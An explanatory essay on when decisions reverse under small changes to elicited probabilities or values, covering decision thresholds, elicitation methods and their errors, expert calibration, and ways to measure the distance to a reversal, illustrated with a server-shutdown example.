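# Decisions that reverse under small changes to elicited values or probabilities

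## What does it mean for a decision to reverse under a small change?

In decision analysis, someone lists the available actions, puts numbers on how likely and how good the consequences of each would be, and takes the action with the best total. Doctors, engineers, health agencies and builders of AI systems all use it. Some of the numbers are measured, but many are judgements made by a person or a model, and judgements carry errors. An *elicited input* is any probability, value or weight obtained by asking a person or a model, or inferred from their choices. A *reversal* is a change in the recommended action caused by a change in the inputs or in how they are described. Reversals are awkward when a small change causes them, sometimes one smaller than the error in the input that changed.

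### Actions, states and expected utility

Actions are what a decision-maker can do. States are facts outside her control that affect how an action turns out, and each pairing of an action with a state yields an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. She values staying dry with the umbrella at 5, getting soaked at 0, and staying dry with her hands free at 10. These values are utilities, and an action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, because she stays dry whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

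Now let the values be 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for a soaking and 8 for a free, dry walk. The walker still ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home. The decision reversed because the spacing between the values changed. Carrying the umbrella used to be halfway between the worst outcome and the best, and now it is a third of the way up.

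This is why an analyst has to elicit utilities rather than read them off a list of preferences. The advice depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, which a ranking doesn't show. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so doubling every utility or adding 7 to each leaves the advice unchanged. One way to elicit the gaps is to ask the walker what chance of a free, dry walk, with a soaking otherwise, would make her indifferent between the gamble and the umbrella, though few people have such an answer ready. An answer of one half gives the first set of numbers, and an answer of one third gives the second.

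Probabilities can be just as hard to estimate. A company may know how often past suspicious logins turned out to be break-ins, but someone must still judge how much the time, place and pattern of tonight's login change the probability of a break-in.

A decision cannot be calculated if an input is missing. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested whether small language models recognize this. In one case, a student may drop out. Needless support costs 100, and failing to help a student who then leaves costs 1,000. Some versions replaced one of the costs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The model should then report a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. Before targeted training, the models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, on only 11% to 43% of items when asked directly.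 Training brought five of the six models to at least 93%.

Where the inputs do exist, they need not be exact, because an error in an input harms the choice only if it moves the input past a point where two actions swap rank. *Bellman Language Models* (2026), a paper on the repeated decisions of AI agents, tests estimated inputs on a simulated coding agent for which every cost can be computed. A language model estimated the probabilities from a one-page description, and a solver chose the moves. The expected cost was 29.94 minutes per task, the same as when the solver had the true probabilities, so any errors in the estimates did not raise it. When the model chose the moves itself, the expected cost was 32.96 minutes, or 32.21 when an earlier model reasoned first. The simulated world was tidier than most real problems, since its list of states was sufficient by design.

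### The server example

Suppose an AI assistant looks after a company's servers and notices a suspicious login to one of them late in the evening. It must either shut that server down overnight or leave it running. The elicited probability of an intrusion is 0.22, and the company has supplied the values.

| | Intrusion (0.22) | No intrusion (0.78) |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down overnight | +80 | −20 |
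| Leave running | 0 | 0 |

The zeros are a baseline and don't mean that leaving a server running with an intruder inside is harmless. Within each state, only the difference between the two actions affects the choice, so we can count leaving the server running as 0 in both columns and measure the shutdown against it. The 80 is the damage a shutdown prevents minus the trouble it causes, and the 20 is the trouble alone. The table also assumes that shutting down tonight does not affect whether someone has already broken in.

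Write p for the probability of intrusion. The expected gain from shutting down is then

80p − 20(1 − p) = 100p − 20 = 100(p − 0.20).

At p = 0.22 the gain is 2, so the assistant should shut the server down, even though the login is probably harmless. At p = 0.20 the gain is zero and the two actions are equally good. That value is the *decision threshold*: the value of an input at which two actions tie and beyond which the recommendation changes. For any choice of this shape,

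threshold = cost / (cost + benefit),

where the cost is what one loses by acting needlessly and the benefit is what one gains by acting when action was called for. Here it is 20/100 = 0.20. For the student above it is 100/1,100, or about 0.09.

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced the threshold approach in 1975 for doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient without knowing whether the patient has the disease. Their 1980 article, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added the option of ordering a test first, which splits the single threshold into two, one between withholding treatment and testing and the other between testing and treating immediately. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the original derivation from four utilities, one for each combination of sick or well and treated or untreated.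 The benefit is the difference in utility that treatment makes to a sick patient, the harm is the difference it makes to a well one, and the threshold is 1/(1 + benefit/harm). With a benefit of 80 and a harm of 20, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), the same 0.20.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against double counting, which can happen here too. If the company says that a shutdown "saves about 18 on a night like this", it has probably already multiplied 80 by 0.22. Using 18 as the benefit in the formula would then count the probability twice.

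Doctors have made little use of the method in practice. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-test and Post-test Probabilities to Medical Decision Making*, blame the requirement to put a figure on every harm and benefit beforehand. They propose rearranging the formula so that, given a probability p of disease, acting is worthwhile if failing to act when one should is at least (1 − p)/p times as bad as acting when one should not. This threshold is 4 for a patient with a 20% chance of disease and about 16 for one with a 6% chance. The doctor only has to judge whether the first error is at least that many times as bad as the second, without putting a figure on either.

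For the server, the required ratio is 0.78/0.22, or about 3.5, and the company's figures give 4. So the recommendation depends on someone being able to tell "four times as bad" from "three and a half times as bad".

A small change to a single input can also reverse the decision. If p falls from 0.22 to below 0.20, the assistant should leave the server running. The same is true if p stays at 0.22 and the cost of a needless shutdown rises from 20 to above about 22.6, because 0.78 times that cost then exceeds 0.22 × 80 = 17.6. Smaller changes to both inputs together can have the same effect.

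A threshold close to the estimate is a problem only if it lies inside the input's plausible range, meaning the set of values that the evidence or the elicitation does not rule out. In that case, Krahn, Naglie and colleagues call the result sensitive to the input in their *Primer on Medical Decision Analysis* (1997). The company's choice would be secure, despite the narrow margin, if the company could be sure that p lies between 0.21 and 0.23, but the choice is sensitive to p if the company cannot rule out 0.19.

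If the company infers its values from what it did on earlier nights instead of asking about them, it will learn little unless it also knows what the manager believed about p. One choice fits many pairs of probabilities and values, as *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) points out for language models. If the benefit was 80, a manager who shut the server down while believing p to be 0.22 must have put the cost of a needless shutdown at 22.6 or less. A manager who believed p to be 0.5 could have put it anywhere up to 80.

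### Near a tie, at a jump, or by description alone

The server case as it stands is a reversal near a tie. As p slides from 0.22 through 0.21 to 0.19, the expected gain from shutting down goes from 2 to 1 to −1. The recommendation flips all at once, but the stakes do not: close to the threshold the options are almost equally good, and an assistant that lands just on the wrong side of it gives up very little in expectation. (Whether that makes such reversals harmless is a harder question than it looks.)

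The input that reverses a decision may affect it only indirectly. *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (Charitos and van der Gaag, 2012) examines a model that estimates the risk of pneumonia in patients on ventilators. For one patient, the model gave a probability of 0.134, just above the 0.12 at which doctors should start gathering more information. One of the model's inputs was the chance that a patient with pneumonia has a raised white cell count, which was set at 0.7. A doctor who saw only the final 0.134 couldn't tell that the advice would have been to withhold treatment without further tests if this input had been below 0.676.

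People and language models often choose with some randomness, so a choice near a tie can flip even when no value or probability has changed. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a standard model of this randomness, in which the chance of picking an action rises smoothly with its expected utility. Under this model, a chooser picks each of two tied actions half the time. If the assistant shuts the server down on one run and leaves it up on the next, with nothing altered in between, the flip is noise rather than a reversal.

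A reversal at a jump instead occurs because a payoff or rule changes abruptly at some value of an input. Suppose the company's contract with a customer carries a flat penalty of 30 once downtime passes eight hours, and the assistant expects the shutdown to last ten minutes less than that. If the estimate rises by 15 minutes, the expected gain from shutting down drops from 2 to −28. The actions now differ greatly in expected value, so a slight error in the duration would lead to a large loss.

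Rules with cut-offs behave similarly. American doctors recommend statins, which lower cholesterol, largely according to a patient's estimated ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The formula in general use overestimated that risk by 40% to 80%, according to *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*, and in 2023 the American Heart Association published a new one. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* compares the two on about 50,000 patients of one clinic network. The average estimated risk fell from 7.5% to 3.6%, and among patients not yet on statins the number eligible fell by 78.2%. The average change was not small, but for a patient just above the cut-off, a drop of a tenth of a percentage point would have been enough to reverse the recommendation, with no change in her arteries. How much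 she loses by this depends on where the cut-off sits. If it marks the risk at which the benefits and harms of statins balance, the two options are nearly equal for her. If someone chose it because it was a round number or suited a budget, the recommendation can reverse where one option is clearly better.

A decision can reverse when only the description of the options changes and every input stays the same. The best-known demonstration is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Rationality of Choice* (1980), by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. They asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain; the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 76% chose the certain option. A second group read the same choice described in terms of deaths.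 Under one programme, 400 people would die; under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 13% chose the certain option.

The effect has held up, but at a smaller size. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) describes a joint replication by 36 teams that found an effect between 53% and 67% as large as the original. Gaines's own 2020 version, which asked about COVID policy, found a gap of only about 5 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance, but most other replications from that year did find the effect. One suspected cause was incomplete wording, since "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400. However, FORRT's replication record *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* lists a 2026 experiment with 1,697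 participants in which the effect persisted when the descriptions were complete and matched.

It is less clear whether the students made a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman thought that rational preferences should not reverse when the wording changes. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, reply that a speaker's choice of words can carry information, and that a person may have no settled preference for the wording to overturn. They also note that both programmes save 200 people on average, so anyone who cares only about the average is indifferent between them and may answer either way.

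These are good points in defence of the students, but they are less help to anyone who has to build a procedure on such answers. If an analyst approves the shutdown when the alert reads "22% chance of intrusion" but refuses it when the alert reads "78% chance that the login is harmless", the formula doesn't determine which answer to use. Language models are also sensitive to wording. Yamin and colleagues wrote each of their problems in eight ways, such as an insurance purchase or a bet, all with the same threshold. Even after training, the models applied the costs less reliably when the wording was new.

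The remaining questions are how to detect a reversal before acting on a recommendation and how to respond to one. Detection requires some idea of how wrong each input could be and how far it is from its threshold. If the answers might depend on wording, it also requires asking in more than one way. Once it finds a reversal, the company might average over its uncertainty and act on the result, or look for an action that does tolerably well across the whole plausible range. It might also add abstention as a third action. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treat abstention as an action with its own utility, after which the agent may hand the decision to a person. Waking an engineer at midnight has a downside, however, and if the assistant abstains without waking anyone, the server keeps running, which is the same as choosing one of the two original options.

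## How far off can elicited values and probabilities be?

The server decision reverses if the probability of intrusion falls by 0.02 or the cost of a needless shutdown rises by about 13%. Whether those changes are small depends on how accurately people can supply such numbers. Much of the evidence on values comes from health economics, where researchers have often used several methods to value the same state of health on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead.

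### Five ways to elicit a value

The standard gamble works like the question about the umbrella, with full health and death in place of a free, dry walk and a soaking. If a respondent is indifferent between her poor health and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of full health, her poor health has a value of 0.8. In a time trade-off, she compares, say, ten years with frequent headaches with a shorter life in full health. If seven healthy years seem just as good, life with headaches has a value of 0.7. (Both examples are from *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years*.)

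Direct rating is simpler, since the respondent only marks a point on a scale from 0 to 100. Some researchers doubt that a rating measures preference at all, because the respondent gives up nothing to make it. In a discrete choice experiment, respondents repeatedly pick the better of two described states rather than stating a number, and a statistical model finds the values that best fit their picks.

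Swing weighting suits outcomes with several attributes. The respondent imagines every attribute at its worst level, gives 100 points to the one she would most like to move to its best level, and scores the other improvements relative to that one. The company's manager might give 100 to avoiding the damage from an intrusion and 20 to avoiding an overnight outage. If a shutdown prevents all the damage, its benefit is 100 − 20 = 80 and its cost is 20, as in the server table. If she had given the outage 25, the benefit would be 75, the threshold would be 0.25, and the assistant should leave the server running.

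### How far the methods disagree

*Do we agree on health state outcomes?* (Balázs and Brodszky, 2026) pooled 12 studies that compared the time trade-off with other methods. In one, 194 Thai patients with cervical cancer valued their own health at 0.80 on average by time trade-off and 0.81 by direct rating. The patients also filled in a standard health questionnaire, which analysts convert into a value using weights elicited from the public. The same answers gave 0.87 with weights from time trade-offs and 0.90 with weights from discrete choices.

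The methods disagree much more for individual patients than they do on average. For the Thai patients, about 95% of the individual differences between time trade-off and rating should fall between −0.52 and 0.51, so one patient's health could be valued at 0.4 by one method and 0.9 by the other. Some averages were also far apart. Iranian patients with colorectal cancer had a mean of 0.42 by time trade-off and 0.72 by questionnaire.

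Some of the disagreement between methods has a known direction. *Health Utility Bias* (Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin, 2008) combined 27 studies and found that standard gambles gave higher values than ratings, whereas time trade-offs and ratings roughly agreed. One reason is that people tend to treat a 0.8 chance of full health as if it were lower, so they demand better odds before they accept the gamble. Another is that they dislike losses more than they like equal gains. Bursztajn and Hamm (1982) also point out, in *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment*, that a patient with a rule against suicide may refuse any gamble on immediate death, whatever she thinks of her health.

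Doctor and colleagues eliminated the gap between gambles and ratings by applying a published correction table, which turns a standard-gamble answer of 0.80 into 0.51. In *QALYs without bias?*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) measured the biases directly and corrected both standard gambles and time trade-offs for them. The differences between the two methods disappeared for all three health states tested.

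Applying such a table everywhere would be risky. Balázs and Brodszky list six comparisons of standard gambles with time trade-offs, and the averages never differ by more than 0.06. Correcting only the standard gambles with the table would create gaps of roughly 0.19 to 0.25. A correction of nearly 0.3 is itself an uncertain input, although agreement between two methods doesn't prove that either is accurate.

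### Asking the same person twice

Answers also change when an interviewer repeats the same question. In *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D*, 21 people in Lebanon repeated a set of standard gambles after three to four weeks. The average value changed by only 0.009, but six of the 21 changed their minds about which of the two worst states was worse. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when two sets of answers match exactly, was 0.667. About a third of the variance was therefore error, which makes the typical error in one answer nearly 0.6 times the standard deviation of all the answers.

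Swing weights were even less stable. In *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach* (Moolla, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), 220 Germans weighed nine aspects of health and wellbeing twice, two weeks apart. Only 42% put the same aspect first both times, which matters because the top aspect gets 100 points and respondents score all the others against it. The intraclass correlation was poor (below about 0.4) for five of the nine weights, and only 0.12 for the factor that places a person's answers on the scale between dead and full health. But the group's average values were similar both times.

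So a health agency that needs the average values of a population can tolerate a lot of noise in individual answers. The company has only one manager to ask, and her second answer may differ a lot from her first.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Repeating a question cannot expose an error that every repeat shares. The classic evidence is from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They offered students pairs of bets with about the same expected value. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose a bet from each pair and later put a price on each bet separately. Someone who prefers the safer bet should also price it higher, but often they didn't:

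| Experiment | Chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher | Chose the riskier bet but priced the safer one higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imagined selling prices | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, imagined buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, selling prices, real winnings | 56% | 11% |

Each percentage is a share of the occasions on which students had chosen that bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the pattern by proposing that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, but not far enough. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. In the first experiment, selling prices averaged $3.56 above expected value for the riskier bets and slightly below it for the safer ones.

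Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether careless answers could explain the table, using a model in which each student truly prefers the safer bet with probability p and makes random errors both in choosing and in pricing. To fit the three experiments, p(1 − p) would have to equal 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, but it can never exceed 0.25. The model comes closest at p = 0.5, where both kinds of reversal should be equally common.

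People can give similar answers each time they are asked and still contradict themselves. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment, a student chose the safer of two bets all three times, but then priced it at 400 points each time and the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550. His prices for each bet varied less than they differed between the bets, so a retest would have made the ranking by price look secure, even though that ranking is wrong if we trust his choices over his prices.

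The experimenters interviewed 11 of the 14 students and pressed them to resolve their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only after hearing how a trader could exploit them. The trader could sell them the riskier bet at their own price, swap it for the safer bet they preferred, and then buy the safer bet back for less. Two students refused to change any answer.

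### Is the value measured or constructed?

Such results may mean that people have stable values but report them with noise. Repeated choices often fit this explanation. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2016) describes a 1951 experiment that offered people a gamble with a one-third chance of losing 5 cents and a two-thirds chance of winning a prize of at least 5 cents. One participant always refused when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. Between 7 and 16 cents, he accepted more often as the prize rose, as one would expect if his preference was fixed but his choices were noisy.

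On the other reading, people often have no number in mind until someone asks, and the one they then construct depends on the question. A student in the 1971 experiment said his assessment of the riskier bet had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

Loomes and Pogrebna's own experiments suggest that each reading is partly right. The reversals largely disappeared when they inferred the value of each bet from repeated choices between the bet and sums of money, but came back strongly when they asked the same people to state values directly. Answers were fairly regular within each type of task, but the two tasks yielded different values.

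How an analyst should vary the inputs to test a recommendation depends on whether the manager has a stable value for an outage or constructs one when asked. If her value is stable, the analyst can vary her answer of 20 by its retest error and see whether the recommendation changes. Asking her more often will narrow that error. If she constructs the value on the spot, the analyst must also vary the question. He could ask what she would pay to avoid the outage, and then have her choose between a certain outage and various chances of a break-in. Suppose the first question gives 20 and the second gives 30, each within 1 point on every repeat. Varying the 20 by 1 point would not change the recommendation to shut down, but using 30 would reverse it.

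### How well calibrated are experts?

Probabilities, unlike values, can eventually be checked against events. Roger Cooke's Classical Model, a method for combining expert judgements, uses such checks to weight the experts. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for the quantities of interest and for test questions from the same field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Over many questions, about 90% of the true answers should fall between an expert's 5th and 95th percentiles. An expert earns weight by being statistically accurate in this sense and by giving narrow ranges.

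*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviewed 49 studies that tested 530 experts on 580 questions in total. About three-quarters of the experts failed a test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level. An expert's 90% range for a quantity is therefore a poor basis for deciding which values are plausible.

Experts also disagree widely, and the method used to combine their estimates affects the size of the error. One panel of 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella; the true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their combined distributions was close to 200. Across the studies, averaging medians typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them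 with weights based on the experts' performance.

Performance weights also did better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies when Cooke and colleagues set the weights using some test questions and scored them on others. Cooke devised the method, but the differences between experts look real, because shuffling answers at random among panel members rarely reproduced them. The gain came from narrower ranges, and statistical accuracy fell slightly. The weights can also depend heavily on which test questions are used. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, an expert's weight could move from 0 to 1 depending on which three questions were left out. If a decision threshold lies near the edge of the combined range, the choice of test questions could determine whether the analyst reports the decision as sensitive.

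### From errors to a plausible range

Suppose the estimate of 0.22 for the server came from three security analysts, who each judged the same login twice, a week apart.

| Analyst | Answers | Average | Range allowing for random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.14, 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.12–0.20 |
| B | 0.19, 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.17–0.25 |
| C | 0.27, 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.25–0.33 |

Each analyst's two answers differ by 0.04, which implies a standard error of about 0.02 for their average. The ranges extend two standard errors either way. Two answers give only a rough estimate of the error, but random error at least shrinks with repetition. Eight answers from each analyst would halve the standard error, which might be enough to show which side of the 0.20 threshold B is on.

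Collecting more answers doesn't reduce bias, so bias needs a different remedy. The company can look up past logins that its analysts rated at around 20%. If only 10% turned out to be break-ins, it should lower the new estimates. If there are too few past cases to tell, it should widen the range. The company has no such record for the cost of an outage, so it should elicit that cost by a second method and use a range that covers both results, unless it has good reason to trust one of them.

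A and C would still disagree even if each answered a hundred times. The company should first find out why. If C knows about a recent attack, for example, A should hear about it and estimate again. If they still disagree and past cases favour neither, the plausible range runs from 0.12 to 0.33. Averaging the ends of the three ranges would be a mistake, because the result, 0.18 to 0.26, excludes the best estimates of both A and C. Cooke and colleagues give a starker example, in which one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely.

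When people disagree about values, it may be that nobody is wrong. *Obstetrical outcome valuations by patients, professionals, and laypersons* found that respondents' group accounted for about 20% of the variance in time trade-off values, mostly because the groups weighted the baby's health differently. An average of their answers would depend on how many patients and how many professionals the researchers had recruited. If the company's sales manager puts the cost of an outage at 30 and its security manager puts it at 10, the company can use 20, but that means counting the two managers' concerns equally, and it can't determine whether to do so by taking more measurements.

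## How is the distance to a reversal calculated?

The company now has a range of 0.12 to 0.33 for the probability of intrusion, and two managers' estimates of the cost of an outage, 10 and 30. Whether these spreads matter depends on how far the inputs can move before the assistant should leave the server running. The *distance to reversal* is the smallest change in one or more inputs that makes another action best. The analyst can find it for a single input with a line of algebra, but for several inputs must first decide how to measure the size of a combined change.

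### From one input to two

A one-way threshold analysis varies one input and holds the others at their estimates. The gain from shutting down is benefit × p − cost × (1 − p), which is 2 with the company's figures. Setting the gain to zero and solving for each input in turn gives that input's threshold.

| Input | Estimate | Threshold | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of intrusion | 0.22 | 0.20 | −9% |
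| Benefit of a shutdown | 80 | 70.9 | −11% |
| Cost of a needless shutdown | 20 | 22.6 | +13% |

This table justifies ignoring an error below 9% only if a single input is wrong. If the true probability and benefit are each 3.7% below the estimates and the true cost is 3.7% above, the gain disappears.

A two-way analysis finds the combinations of two inputs at which the options tie. For the probability and the cost, these form the curve cost = 80p/(1 − p). Shutting down is better below the curve, and leaving the system running is better above it. At p = 0.22 the cost can rise to 22.6 before the decision reverses, but at p = 0.21 it can rise only to 21.3. Suppose the company had narrowed p to between 0.205 and 0.235, and the cost to between 18 and 22. Neither range contains its one-way threshold, so two one-way analyses would show no reversal. Yet with p at 0.205 and the cost at 22, the gain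 from a shutdown is −1.1, so the decision reverses.

An analyst can draw such a region for two inputs and perhaps three. With more inputs, she has to search for the nearest reversal by calculation.

### The smallest joint change

The idea goes back to two articles in the journal *Operations Research*. In *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors*, Isaacs (1963) derived a formula for how sensitive a choice is to errors in subjective probabilities. Fishburn, Murphy and Isaacs (1968) returned to the problem under the same title and outlined six ways to help a decision-maker who cannot find probabilities that fully satisfy her. One was to tell her how much she would have to change her estimates before another action became best, and they gave an iterative algorithm for finding the smallest such change.

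For two actions A and B, with A ahead under the estimated probabilities p, the problem is to find new probabilities q that

- minimise the distance between q and p,
- subject to: the q's sum to 1, none is negative, and B's expected utility under q is at least as high as A's.

Here is a case with three states.

| | State 1 (0.5) | State 2 (0.3) | State 3 (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
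| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 6.0 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 6 | 5.9 |
| A minus B | 6 | −9 | −1 | 0.1 |

The calculation needs only the bottom row. A is 6 better than B in the first state and 9 worse in the second, so each unit of probability moved from the first state to the second reduces A's lead by 15. That lead is 0.1, so moving 0.1/15, or about 0.0067, eliminates it. The two options tie when the first probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4933 and the second rises from 0.3 to 0.3067. Other transfers would have to be larger to produce a tie, at 0.0125 from the third state to the second or 0.0143 from the first to the third.

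In general, the smallest transfer equals the lead divided by the difference between A's greatest and least advantage, provided the state where A's advantage is greatest has at least that much probability. If there are more than two actions, the analyst repeats the calculation for each rival and takes the smallest result.

The Euclidean distance between the old and new probabilities (the square root of the summed squares of the changes) is about 0.0094. Few people could tell a probability of 0.5 from one of 0.4933, so we can't rely on an expert's three numbers to choose between A and B.

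The same arithmetic works for weights if the three columns are treated as criteria and the probabilities as their weights. Rios Insua and French (1991), in *A framework for sensitivity analysis in discrete multi-objective decision-making*, complained that earlier methods were mostly rules of thumb for particular decision aids, and that nearly all of them varied only one or two inputs at a time. Their framework lets all the inputs vary together. It first identifies which options could compete with the current best one, then measures how far away the reversals are. This required a lot of computation for the computers of the time. Proll, Salhi and Rios Insua (2001), in *Improving an optimization-based framework for sensitivity analysis in multi-criteria decision-making*, worried that the framework would be too slow for meetings where managers wanted immediate answers, and looked for ways to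 solve fewer optimisation problems.

Flachs and De Smet (2026), in *Recent developments in sensitivity analysis for PROMETHEE methods*, formulate the problem for one widely studied method of ranking options on several criteria. They minimise the total absolute change in the weights, subject to the weights staying non-negative, summing to 1 and producing the ranking the analyst wants to test. They distinguish how much the inputs can change without disturbing a ranking from how much they must change to produce a different one. The second calculation is more useful in a dispute, because it shows the smallest change in weights that a manager who favours another option would need her colleagues to accept. An extension limits how many weights may change, which is useful if she would rather argue about one weight than several.

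The calculation is easy here because the weights affect the scores linearly. PROMETHEE also has thresholds for how large a difference on a criterion must be before it counts in full. Their effect on the ranking is neither linear nor convex, so a search that improves its answer step by step could stop at a reversal that is not the nearest one.

### What counts as a small change?

The transfer of 0.0067 is the nearest tie if distance means total absolute change. Other measures of distance pick out slightly different probabilities.

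| Measure | Nearest probabilities at which A and B tie | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Total absolute change | 0.4933, 0.3067, 0.2000 | 0.0133 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.4935, 0.3068, 0.1997 | 0.0094 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.4931, 0.3064, 0.2005 | 0.00012 |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory, depends on the ratios between new and old probabilities. *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation* (2026) uses it to define a "decision robustness radius" around an approximate probability distribution. For every distribution inside that radius, the recommended action has a loss within a chosen tolerance.

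In this case, all three measures give the same result for practical purposes, except on whether the third state becomes slightly more or slightly less likely. The distances are in different units, so 0.0133 can't be meaningfully compared with 0.00012. The measures differ far more for rare events. Raising a probability from 0.001 to 0.011 is as large a change as raising one from 0.50 to 0.51 by Euclidean distance, but about 80 times as large by Kullback–Leibler divergence. An expert who says "one in a thousand" probably did not mean "eleven in a thousand", whereas hardly anyone can distinguish 50% from 51%. The Euclidean measure is therefore likely to give false alarms for rare events.

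The distance also depends on the starting point. Barron and Schmidt (1988) offered two procedures for finding the closest weights at which two options tie. One starts from weights supplied by the user and minimises squared changes. The other starts from equal weights and uses entropy. Starting from equal weights is informative if nobody has elicited weights, but someone with firm views about her weights will want to know the distance from those.

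Scaling causes more trouble when the inputs are of different kinds. Suppose the company looks for the smallest combined Euclidean change in the probability of intrusion and the cost of an outage. The answer depends on the unit used for the probability, even though the facts and the boundary stay the same. If the company writes the probability as 0.22, the nearest reversal lowers it to 0.20 and leaves the cost almost unchanged, because a change of 1 in the cost counts as 50 times as large as a change of 0.02 in the probability. If it writes the probability as 22%, the nearest reversal lowers it by about 1.2 percentage points and raises the cost by about 1.

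A reasonable remedy is to measure each change in units of that input's standard error. If the standard error is 0.02 for the probability and 5 for the cost, reversing the decision takes a change of one standard error in the probability alone, or about half of one in the cost alone. The nearest joint reversal is at a probability of 0.216 and a cost of 22, about 0.46 standard errors away. Most of the movement is now in the cost, so the company should examine that input more closely. This method requires an estimate of each error, and the errors may be correlated, for instance if one anxious manager supplied both numbers. But leaving the inputs unscaled also makes an assumption about their errors, usually a worse one.

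When inputs can vary freely, without having to sum to 1, the Euclidean problem is to find the distance from a point to a line. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) applies this to an agent that cannot fully observe its surroundings and whose goal is a point in a plane. The goal can shift in any direction by up to its distance from the line on which two actions tie without reversing the choice between them. For some observations, the comparison between the actions doesn't depend on the goal, so no change of goal can reverse the choice.

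Ringuest (1997) counts a decision as insensitive only if the nearest reversal is far from the estimates and also requires a change in the rank order of the probabilities or weights. The choice between A and B fails both conditions. The nearest reversal is close to the estimates, and when B overtakes A, the first state is still the most likely and the third still the least likely. The rank-order condition makes sense for people who are confident about which state is more likely but not by how much. However, a decision could fail it even if the nearest reversal lay well outside any range that the experts would accept.

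One might also object that a tie is too early to raise the alarm. In 1969, *Sensitivity of Bayes Procedures to the Prior Distribution* modified the approach of Fishburn and colleagues to look for the nearest probabilities at which switching would gain some fixed amount. If nobody cares about gains below 0.5, then A's lead of 0.1 has to become a deficit of 0.5, and the transfer from the first state to the second is 0.6/15 = 0.04, six times as large as before. *Post-Solve Robustness in Decision Engines* (2026) proposes much the same margin for software that schedules or allocates resources: the smallest disturbance that makes the current plan unworkable or leaves it more than a set amount short of the best. (Info-gap theory goes further and uses a distance of this kind to choose between actions.)

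### How biased would a trial have to be?

A medical guideline panel that must recommend one of many treatments rarely has a trial that compares them all. Network meta-analysis compares them by pooling trials that each cover a few. If one trial compares B with A and another compares C with B, the two together give an indirect comparison of C with A. But some trials may be biased, perhaps because patients knew which treatment they were getting. In *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta‐analysis*, Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2017) calculate how large such a bias would have to be to change the recommendation.

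Their method relies on the fact that, in the standard models, shifting one trial's result moves the estimated gap between two treatments in strict proportion. The constant of proportion is the trial's influence on that gap, and

threshold = gap between the two treatments / influence of the trial on that gap.

Suppose the best treatment leads a rival by 0.2, and each unit added to a trial's result shrinks the lead by 0.4. The result must then rise by 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 before the two treatments tie. In the server calculation, the lead is 2 and changes by 100 per unit of the probability of intrusion, so that probability must change by 2/100 = 0.02 to produce a tie.

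For each trial, Phillippo and colleagues compute this threshold against every rival treatment and keep the nearest one in each direction. The trial's result can move between these two thresholds without changing the recommendation. If the trial's 95% confidence interval extends beyond either threshold, sampling error might reverse the recommendation even without bias.

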